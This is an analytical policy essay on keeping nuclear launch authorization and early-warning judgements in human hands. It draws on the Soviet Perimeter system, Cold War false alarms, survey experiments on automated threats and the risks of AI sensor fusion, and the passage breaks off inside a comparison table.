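Launch crews are a limited check. Two of the five crews are enough to launch the squadron's missiles, so at least four would have to refuse to stop a launch. They also know little about why the President gave the order. But they are the last people who could notice that something is badly wrong, such as a launch order arriving on a quiet day with no crisis in the news. Without them, no one would be left to question a forged or mistaken message that had passed the authentication check. A declaration should therefore name the crews'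 acts, as well as the leader's decision, as human-only.

The declaration should also address orders to cancel a launch. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch, so a cancellation only helps if it arrives before the crews turn their keys, reaches bombers still in flight, or stops a later round of strikes. Most existing promises do not mention cancellation. A rule that only humans may cancel would go too far, because electronic locks already block orders that lack the right codes, and no one wants them to stop. A workable rule would let machines block invalid orders, but only a human could start a launch or cancel a valid order. If machines could cancel valid orders, a software fault or an intruder could disarm the state.

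### Why a human should decide

One argument for human-only authorization concerns responsibility. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who generally favour a larger role for AI in nuclear deterrence, still want "accountable humans" to make the moral judgement about nuclear use. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) quote them as evidence that even relative optimists about AI would leave this decision to humans. Taken alone, the argument is weaker than it seems, because a leader who switches on an automatic launch system is responsible for what it does, much as someone who lays a mine is responsible for the explosion.

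But the leader cannot respond to facts that the system's designers did not foresee, and in this case an error would be permanent. Schwartz and Horowitz draw a comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a mistaken launch could destroy a city and start a larger exchange before anyone had found the fault.

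These reasons would be weaker if automation met a pressing military need, but it hardly does while leaders are alive. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that armed forces want AI for fast, repeated searches for moving targets. Nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets that planners chose in advance. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

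Automation could save a little time. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon's command centre could send the order within one minute of hearing it from the President, and land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after receiving it. Automating everything after the decision would therefore save at most three minutes, and probably less, because the machinery itself takes some of that time. Two more minutes would make a difference to a President who has eight to decide, but only for launch on warning, and gaining them would mean removing the people who might catch a false order. Automating the decision itself would save more time, but it would eliminate the deliberation that the time is meant to allow.

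A promise not to hand over the launch decision would matter more when the leader is dead or unable to communicate than in a normal crisis. AI Frontiers argues that politicians would never surrender the most important choice of their lives, and that this is why Biden and Xi found it easy to agree. Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, calls their statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). Both are probably right about a normal crisis, in which leaders have so little reason to hand over the decision that the promise may seem empty.

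### Retaliation without a leader: Perimeter

Soviet planners in the 1970s feared that a sudden strike would kill the leadership and leave their missiles without orders. They built a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as "Dead Hand", to make sure the missiles would still fire.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how the system worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. US officials corroborated key details. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which allowed the station to act without further instructions. Its equipment then monitored whether it was still in contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons were exploding nearby. If contact broke and explosions followed, the equipment assembled a launch order and transmitted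 it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets would pass over the missile fields and radio the order directly to the missiles, which could fire without their crews. In Blair's account, a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" at the station, and everything else was automatic.

US intelligence had tracked an exercise of the system on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site, and 40 minutes later an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan launched on its signal. This is good evidence that the system's final step worked. But satellites and radars cannot show whether a sensor or a person triggered the command rocket, and later accounts disagree about this.

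*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on the Russian arsenal, describes a larger role for people. It lists three conditions for retaliation without a direct order from the top. The command system must have lost contact with the supreme commander, sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the supreme commander must have authorized this kind of retaliation beforehand. A central or reserve command centre could then launch with its own codes. A human would give the order, and Perimeter's rockets would transmit it.

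According to the same chapter, the designers originally planned an automatic mode. Once someone had activated the system, it would have fired the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop it, and "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed it.

Other sources disagree about whether Perimeter needs a human to authorize a launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarizes a report by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. In that summary, authority passes to a single man in a hidden bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three duty officers there. Ford, by contrast, writes of a "robot brain" that would launch the remaining arsenal, and RAND analysts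 describe an automated system that needs no real-time commands from national leaders. The RAND analysts list a false reading by this system as one of three paths to an accidental nuclear war.

Russian veterans also contradict one another about Perimeter. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* and an earlier entry on the same Russian defence policy blog translate accounts from two of them. Colonel Mikhail Timoshenko wrote that Perimeter "made decisions independently" and that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, insisted that it still works and that Russia has improved it, but he did not explain what triggers it.

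The chapter's version is the most convincing because it explains how the others could have arisen. A writer who had heard about the automatic plan could easily mistake it for the finished system. But the evidence for the chapter's version is thin. The chapter itself says there is "almost no information" on Russian command and control, and it relies heavily on a 1995 book by Blair and work by Yarynich, so it does not independently confirm either man's account.

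The uncertainty matters for the wording of a pledge because a human decides something in every version. Even in Blair's description, senior officers choose to activate the system before the attack. A government could cite that choice to claim that its dead hand complies with a promise of human control. To exclude this, the pledge has to require that a human with the power to refuse decides after the event that is supposed to trigger the launch. An officer in a bunker who knows that bombs have fallen and may still hold back would satisfy this rule, but a team that only performs mechanical steps would not.

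A state that accepts the rule might lose a safety benefit, for which Perimeter's defenders make a serious case. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes interviews in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two of Thompson's sources, said that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait when a warning might be false.

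But people can provide this assurance too, if enough of them survive. The Soviet Union planned reserve command posts in aircraft, on trains and under a mountain, and the United States maintains airborne command posts that can send launch orders. Russia is still spending on the human part of its system. In 2020, President Vladimir Putin told officials to continue upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020). Automatic launch adds assurance only if an attack kills everyone with launch authority at all of these posts but leaves usable missiles.

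Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin think this danger is growing. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize their case, hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave so little time that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Such a system would also create a new target. An enemy who could blind it might hope to strike without retaliation, and a third party who could feed it false data might start a war between two others. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games in which some teams had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automated system could be dangerous even if it never failed, because an opponent who believed they could make it fail might attack.

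The human in the bunker did not make retaliation certain either. Asked what he would do there alone, Yarynich told Thompson (2009), "I cannot say if I would push the button." This doubt weakens deterrence, but if the sensors were wrong, the officer's hesitation would be the only thing left that could prevent a war.

### Ford's exception for all-out war

Ford's own example is set after nuclear war has begun and nobody can contain it. A government might then turn to "damage limitation", which means destroying as many of the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used. Ford suggests "there may well be some logic" in letting AI conduct such a campaign on its own, including releasing weapons.

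Ford reasons from cases in which people already accept machines that kill. A warship under missile attack can switch its close-in defence guns to automatic, because no sailor could aim quickly enough. Even an old anti-tank mine explodes without anyone's command, within limits that a person set. Ford therefore asks when a machine may act alone, and within what limits. He thinks machines would be bad at deterrence and at controlling escalation, which depend on leaders' fears, values and judgements. He considers these human factors far less important in damage limitation, where the task is to find and destroy weapons and speed is nearly all that counts. He acknowledges that letting machines act alone in damage limitation would break with the Biden-Xi statement, but doubts that anyone would care "if the world were already burning".

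The comparison with the ship's gun is weakest on speed. A defensive gun must fire within seconds, and human approval would use up most of that time. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so one minute for human approval would add only about 3% to the time from order to impact. The delay would matter more for missiles from a nearby submarine, which would arrive sooner. But if the enemy's mobile launchers can move during the flight, tracking them is a bigger problem than the delay, and a human-only rule for launch does not prevent AI from helping to track them.

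The gun also fires at incoming missiles over open sea, as Ford himself notes. Damage-limitation strikes would detonate nuclear weapons on another country's territory, some of them near towns. They might also kill the leaders or destroy the communications needed to end the war. Even if most of the damage has been done by then, whether to continue is still a political question.

Someone would also have to recognize that all-out war had begun, but in the first hour a limited strike, a false alarm and the start of a full exchange could look much alike. A leader who switched on the automated launch system too early would turn a limited strike or a false alarm into a full exchange. The government would also have to build, connect and test the system in peacetime, so every other state would have to contend with it in ordinary crises as well. Those are serious risks to accept for a capability that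 would be useful only in a war everyone had already lost.

Ford offers the idea as a possibility without recommending a programme, but it shows why a pledge should cover wartime explicitly. The US policy in the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does so with the words "in all cases", while someone could argue that the Biden-Xi sentence lapsed when the war began.

### Authority delegated in advance

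A state can also prepare for the loss of its leaders by giving officers advance permission to launch. This keeps machines out, so it satisfies a human-only rule, but it takes the decision away from elected leaders.

For decades, the United States authorized some military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Knight-Boyle traces the practice to April 1956, when President Dwight Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further, letting certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the President or had no time to. In 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

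Some of these orders left the officers very little to decide. From 1957 to 1968, instructions code-named "Furtherance" called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them, or neither, had attacked. The instructions involved no computer, but they fixed the response in advance and ignored the circumstances, which is the main defect of a badly designed machine. President Lyndon Johnson changed them in October 1968 on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers.

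Writers disagree about how long delegation lasted. Blair wrote in 1993 that the arrangements had existed until at least the mid-1980s and "presumably remain in effect". He called them an American version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people. Knight-Boyle, who had access to documents released since then, says the last formal delegation ended in 1992, when the commander of NORAD lost a narrow authority to use low-yield weapons to defend North America. Her account is probably more reliable, though much of the record is still classified. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that the government gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

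A government that wants elected leaders to keep the decision therefore has to promise that separately, as Britain did with its phrase "human political control". But if it rules out both automatic launch and delegation, it can retaliate only if at least one authorized leader is still alive and connected. A government that doubts it can ensure this will feel more pressure to launch on warning, before the leader is lost. That pressure is a reason to spend money on succession plans and protected communications, but a much weaker reason to hand the decision to a computer, because a trusted deputy in a safe place would also relieve it.

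### What automation might gain a state

Apart from surviving an attack, a government might want automatic launch to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it may become more believable if a machine will carry it out regardless. Theorists compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car.

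Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin vaguely warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. In the second, he explicitly threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, and humans would decide whether to launch. The third version contains the same explicit threat, but an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In the second and third versions, Western intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

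Everyone read the vague version first. Members of the public then read one of the explicit versions, chosen at random, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The second experiment was a harder test because it left out a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The wording shown to the MPs also left it out. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit human one.

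| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Lower: support for defying it fell by about 9 points |
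| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The results for MPs deserve the most weight, since people like them would influence the actual decision. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at around 39% whether a human or a machine controlled the launch, yet they were somewhat less willing to defy the machine, by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a computer that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

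*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article by the same two researchers, says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. For the MPs, the 2025 paper supports only the claim about backing down. Much of the overall effect came from making the threat explicit. In the first experiment, 35% of the public thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, against 56% after an explicit threat of either kind.

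A state that promises to keep launch authorization human-only may give up some bargaining power, but probably not much. The experiments tested automation under favourable conditions, because participants were told as a fact that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat. Moscow kept its Perimeter system secret, so it could not have been much use for making threats.

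Critics of nuclear coercion would question even this modest benefit. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite as leading sceptics, studied past crises and found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve more than self-defence. The strategy also has an internal problem, because the opponent can still hope that the leader will switch the machine off, but without a switch, a sensor error could start the war that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary. Explicit threats had political drawbacks too. Compared with the vague warning, they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up nuclear weapons.

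Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automatic launch, and they suggest international agreements as one remedy. Their findings give states a practical reason to make such agreements, because each government has a small incentive to automate but would be worse off if its rivals did. A state that promises not to automate therefore gives up little, and it can benefit if its rivals make the same promise.

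### A human can be reckless too

A human-only pledge does not protect anyone from a leader who makes a terrible decision without help from a machine. The US President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and has no legal duty to consult anyone, and the pledge does not change that. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this arrangement.

Former officials told Knight-Boyle that the system would resist a President who wanted to start a nuclear war for no reason. Kehler said he would have asked what was happening and why they were having the conversation. Officers must also refuse an illegal order. But these safeguards need time. They would work best when the President contacts the military unexpectedly on a calm day, and worst when the military has just woken the President with news of incoming missiles. If that warning were false, even a careful leader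 could make a disastrous choice.

Russia reportedly has a different safeguard. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander cannot issue a launch order until the early-warning system has sent a "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there would be no such signal, so staff at the central command post would have to generate one by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister. This lets the military leadership stop the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone. The safeguard relies partly on a machine blocking the order, which a human-only rule would still allow because it only bars machines from completing a launch.

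## Should warning assessment and attack characterization be human-only?

A leader who keeps the launch decision still depends on a warning system to learn that an attack is under way. When a sensor detects something that looks like a missile, someone has to judge whether the attack is real (warning assessment) and what kind of attack it is (attack characterization). People can make both judgements with help, but detection requires sensors.

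### Why detection needs machines

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe the US Defense Support Program satellites, which watched for missile launches from about 1970. Each had a row of roughly 6,000 infrared pixels that swept across the face of the earth every ten seconds. An onboard processor removed the slowly changing background, so the satellite sent only about half a percent of its data to the ground. Russian satellites sent down nearly all their data for computers on the ground to sort.

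Software then compared the remaining readings with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Some readings still got through. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that in 1979 the warning centres held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats.

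Detection therefore requires fixed-rule software. A state could still promise to exclude machine learning, but the promise would be hard to keep. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Older filters do much the same job. A state that banned the new software would have to explain why engineers may tune a filter on past launches but a program may not. A human-only rule makes more sense for the judgements that follow detection.

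### How satellites and radars check each other

Warning centres want both a satellite and a radar to report an attack because the two have different causes of false alarms. Sunlight on a cloud can set off a satellite alarm, but it gives no radar echo like a missile's. If a radar mistakes a dead rocket falling out of orbit for a missile, the satellite will detect no burning engine. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that Soviet planners also wanted sensors that relied on different physics. Radars also measured trajectories more accurately, which helped in estimating the size of an attack, so adding radar improves characterization as well as assessment.

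In 1980, American satellites and the coastal radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts. These included NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also sent the other three its analysis of the same data, so their duty officers had two displays to compare. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD.

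If something looked threatening, the duty officers at the four posts conferred. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This happened four times between October 1979 and June 1980, each time for a false alarm. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the President, but Hart and Goldwater found that one had never been held.

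### Errors between the sensors and the screen

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a full-scale Soviet attack because simulated data from a test had entered the live warning system. Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

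The best record of what happened next is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, included with a White House memo by Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had the direct feeds, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

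Ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the President's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. But Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown had the best access to the facts but also an interest in reassuring the President, so it is unclear how far the alarm spread.

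On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

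Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts had different numbers. The response took longer to stop, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Budura's timeline in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) suggests that the conference closed about half an hour after the first false figures. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again.

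One of these alarms nearly reached the President. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounts that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. On either date, Brzezinski did not call Carter because Odom could report sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

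NORAD made ordinary engineering repairs. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, NORAD moved testing to a separate $16 million site, added error checks and changed the test message. It also required its commander to release every outgoing warning. SAC's bomber crews would now wait until NORAD had enough confidence in a warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* records that false events had still not stopped by 1985.

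### Errors in the sensors

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had mistaken an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a missile. Its "high confidence" presumably meant that the track looked like a missile's, not that Moscow was likely to have started a war. Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

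The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 lasted longer, and there was less evidence to contradict it. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre that checked warnings from a satellite system that had entered service that year. The satellites viewed American missile fields at the edge of the earth, so that a missile would show up against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana lined up, and Forden and colleagues infer that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The computer reported one launch, then four more.

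Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also knew that Soviet ground radars showed no attack, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* in Johnson's Russia List. Others could probably also have stopped a Soviet response, because the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, who seem to have been calling him for information. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite at a different angle as a backup, and programmers later rewrote the software to filter out the kind of reflections that had caused the false alarm.

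Petrov used the size of the reported attack to judge whether it was real, so his warning assessment depended on attack characterization. If a state reserved only the assessment for humans, its officers would have to base their judgment on a missile count determined by software. This is a good reason to declare both functions human-only.

His reasoning would have failed in November 1979. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a false attack that had all the signs of an all-out strike. An officer who believed that real wars begin with massive attacks would have taken it as confirmation that the attack was real, and only data from another source could have helped.

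### Real rockets with the wrong meaning

In two other alarms, the sensors detected real rockets, and the problem was in characterizing them. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four missile launches. The system projected a "fan" of possible landing places for each missile. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. GAO expected that such errors could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

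The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 was a harder case. Scientists had launched the rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Its early stages burned out below the Russian radars' horizon. When the rest came into view, the spent third stage trailed behind the rocket much as a discarded first stage trails behind a Trident, the US submarine-launched missile. The fourth stage then flew at about the speed and altitude of a Trident's second stage and dropped its nosecone at a similar point. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to raise an alarm at these signs.

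The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it could still have been part of an attack. It crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, so it could have been a warhead meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger strike. Russia's satellites covered the American missile fields and detected no launches there, but they did not cover the oceans where other Tridents might be. The Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert, and President Boris Yeltsin took part in the assessment.

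Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Some Western analysts treated it as a possible failure of Russian command, while Russian experts replied that it had proved their system worked. Podvig, who had co-written the alarmed 2000 article, argued two years later that Moscow had designed its warning system to detect a massive attack and had never relied on it to catch isolated launches. On this view, a single rocket was unlikely to bring retaliation. That is plausible, but Russia has never released the official details.

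### What the false alarms cannot show

These incidents are evidence that people who had a second source of data used it well, which is a narrower claim than the usual one that human judgement prevents nuclear war. In 1979 and 1980 the direct feeds exposed the error, and a simple program that compared the two displays might have caught it just as quickly. Judgement played a larger part in Petrov's case, but the evidence for that case comes largely from his own later account.

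The larger gap is that no one has ever assessed a real nuclear missile attack. American officers considered 147 possible threats in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, and none turned out to be an attack. Someone who answered "false alarm" every time would have had the same perfect score. The record therefore doesn't show how often people would dismiss a real attack, the error that worries military planners most. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had rejected the June data, and asked whether the same officers could have recognized a real attack that followed a burst of false numbers.

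Leaders also did not expect war on the days these alarms happened, with 1983 as a partial exception. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officials might have done something worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations had been tenser. A list like this might also include only false alarms that ended safely, because one that led to nuclear war might have left no one to record it.

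### What one alarm is worth

An example with hypothetical numbers shows why the second source matters so much. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000.

Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the other days. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so any given alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real, even though the sensor is right on 99.9% of days without an attack. The assumed risk of attack is also high, at nearly 4% a year, and a lower risk would reduce the 9%.

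If a second sensor had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, about 98 of the 100 attacks would trigger both sensors, and both would give a false alarm on only about one of the million days. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99%.

That result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the second sensor sometimes repeats the first one's mistake:

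| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |

If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's errors, two alarms are little better evidence of an attack than one. If it repeats even 1% of them, a false alarm from both sensors is about ten times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent.

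AI that combines several sensors into one verdict can create this overlap. Suppose a model receives satellite and radar data and reports an attack with 97% confidence. If it mistook a weak radar signal for a missile because the satellite data already pointed to one, the two sources are not independent. The screen would still show them agreeing. A fault in the model could also distort its reading of both sources. An officer should therefore count the combined verdict as one alarm, however many sensors went into it.

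A well-designed model could account for overlapping errors and output 16% instead of 99%, and it would probably do the arithmetic better than a tired, frightened person. But its designers would have to know how often the errors overlap. Soviet engineers chose their satellites' viewing angle to avoid reflected sunlight and did not foresee that the same angle could sometimes make the reflections stronger.

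Specialists' views on using AI for early warning depend partly on the kind of AI they mean. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop classed early warning as a low-stakes use, with fixed-rule programs in mind. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a second workshop a year later warned that using AI to integrate early-warning sensor data might raise the risk of accidental error.

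### Would officers question the machine?

A human check adds safety only if the human is ready to disagree with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could turn confirmation into a formality. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop heard that people often assume machine output is more reliable than human output, and follow machine instructions even when there are obvious reasons not to. They also worried that officers who rely on software would lose the ability to work without it. These were experts' summaries of research in other settings, so they don't establish how often a warning officer would accept a false verdict. The participants asked for more psychological research on how people respond to AI analyses.

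The Cold War alarms give mixed evidence. NORAD's staff took the November 1979 display seriously at first, and in another alarm SAC sent crews to their bombers after NORAD had said it saw nothing. But starting engines was a minor, reversible precaution, so it does not prove that the controller believed the screen. In both cases officers began to doubt the computers within minutes, helped by visible errors such as missing launches or numbers that made no sense. Users of a fused AI verdict might not have such clues, because a learned model could produce a false attack warning in which every detail fits.

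In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest using an "event tree", a method from nuclear power safety, to calculate the risk of an accidental launch. The tree starts with one failure, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and multiplies the probabilities that each later safeguard also fails. They suggest keeping the total risk below, for example, 1 in 10 million a year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI reports a false attack once in ten years, backup systems miss 1 in 1,000 of these errors, and officers miss 1 in 1,000 of those that reach them. The risk is then 1 in 10 million a year, which uses up the whole allowance. If automation bias makes the officers accept 1 in 10 of the false reports that reach them, the risk rises a hundredfold to 1 in 100,000 a year. Both cases have a human in the loop, and the organization chart would be the same.

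Saltini and Pan conclude that states should commit to a numerical limit on risk, because promises of human control create a false sense of security. Their criticism of such promises is fair, but nobody can measure the human failure rate in a real attack, so a government could choose whatever estimate brought its system under the limit. They accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Their method is more useful for comparing designs, since it shows how much the risk depends on whether the officer has something to check the AI against.

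Officers might also trust the software too little. Saltini and Pan point out that an operator who distrusts it may hesitate when speed matters. If the system often raised false alarms, its users would learn to ignore it, even when a warning was correct.

### What AI could improve

The strongest argument for AI in warning is that it could reduce false alarms. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 day in 10,000 would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 9% to about 50%. Improving detection from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change that probability. Agahi describes how AI could rule out objects that do not move like missiles, compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures, detect signs of a faulty sensor, and search more data than analysts can handle in a crisis. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*,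 interviewed 32 experts and identified greater confidence in warnings as one of three main opportunities.

AI might also notice an attack that a fixed filter would discard. The risk of missing an attack matters even to people who worry more about accidental war, because a government that doubts its warning system may put its forces on higher alert or give more officers permission to launch.

Past false alarms are a useful test of these hopes. Fault-detection software might have caught the random 2s of June 1980, though simpler error checks were enough. A model trained on many years of cloud reflections might have dismissed the 1983 alarm, but the Soviet system was new and had no such history. A model trained on data about research rockets might have recognized the Black Brant in 1995. The November 1979 case is the least encouraging, because the false data came from a simulated attack, and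 a model trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified the attack as real.

Developers can train a model to detect missiles on plenty of real launches, including tests, space launches and the Iraqi Scud missiles of the 1991 Gulf War, all of which American satellites reportedly detected. But if the model must judge whether a nuclear attack is under way, the correct answer in every real example is no. A model trained only on those examples could score perfectly by never reporting an attack. To train it to report one, developers must invent attacks, so it will learn to recognize the attacks they imagined.

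The judgement also depends on facts that sensors don't detect. Agahi argues that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Developers could feed a model intelligence reports and news, but this would weaken the check, because a model that rates an attack as more likely during a crisis will classify ambiguous signals as missiles. Some adjustment for the crisis would be right, since in the worked example a daily attack risk of 1 in 100 would raise the probability that one alarm is real to 91%. But a person should make that adjustment openly, because if the model has already made it, an officer who knows about the crisis might count it twice.

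AI could save less time than its supporters hope, because no software can shorten the wait of about 15 minutes for land-based missiles to rise above the radar horizon. AI could speed up the work afterwards. It could also make leaders confident enough to act on satellite data alone, which would gain them more than ten minutes but sacrifice radar's independent check. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop feared that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions and leave leaders less time to think. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, report a proposal to reverse this with "default-to-delay" logic, under which unusual data would slow the process down instead of speeding up the alert. This suits a state that can wait, but an attacker who learned of it might try to produce unusual data on purpose.

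### Three possible commitments

A state could cover warning assessment and attack characterization with one of three rules. It could keep AI out of both functions. It could use AI but require a human to confirm every judgment that an attack is under way. Or it could require a human to reach that judgment from at least one source that no AI has processed, whatever the AI concludes. The British, French and US promise about "informing" nuclear decisions covers both functions, but it doesn't specify which rule it requires.

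No government publishes timings for such rules. The estimates below use the November 1979 alarm and a scenario in which missiles are launched from Russia. In that scenario, there are about eight minutes between radar confirmation and the president's deadline for a decision.

| Rule | Main benefit | Main weakness | Estimated cost under launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free | No learned model can mislead the officers | Gives up better discrimination | No added time, but loses any minutes AI would save out of the eight |
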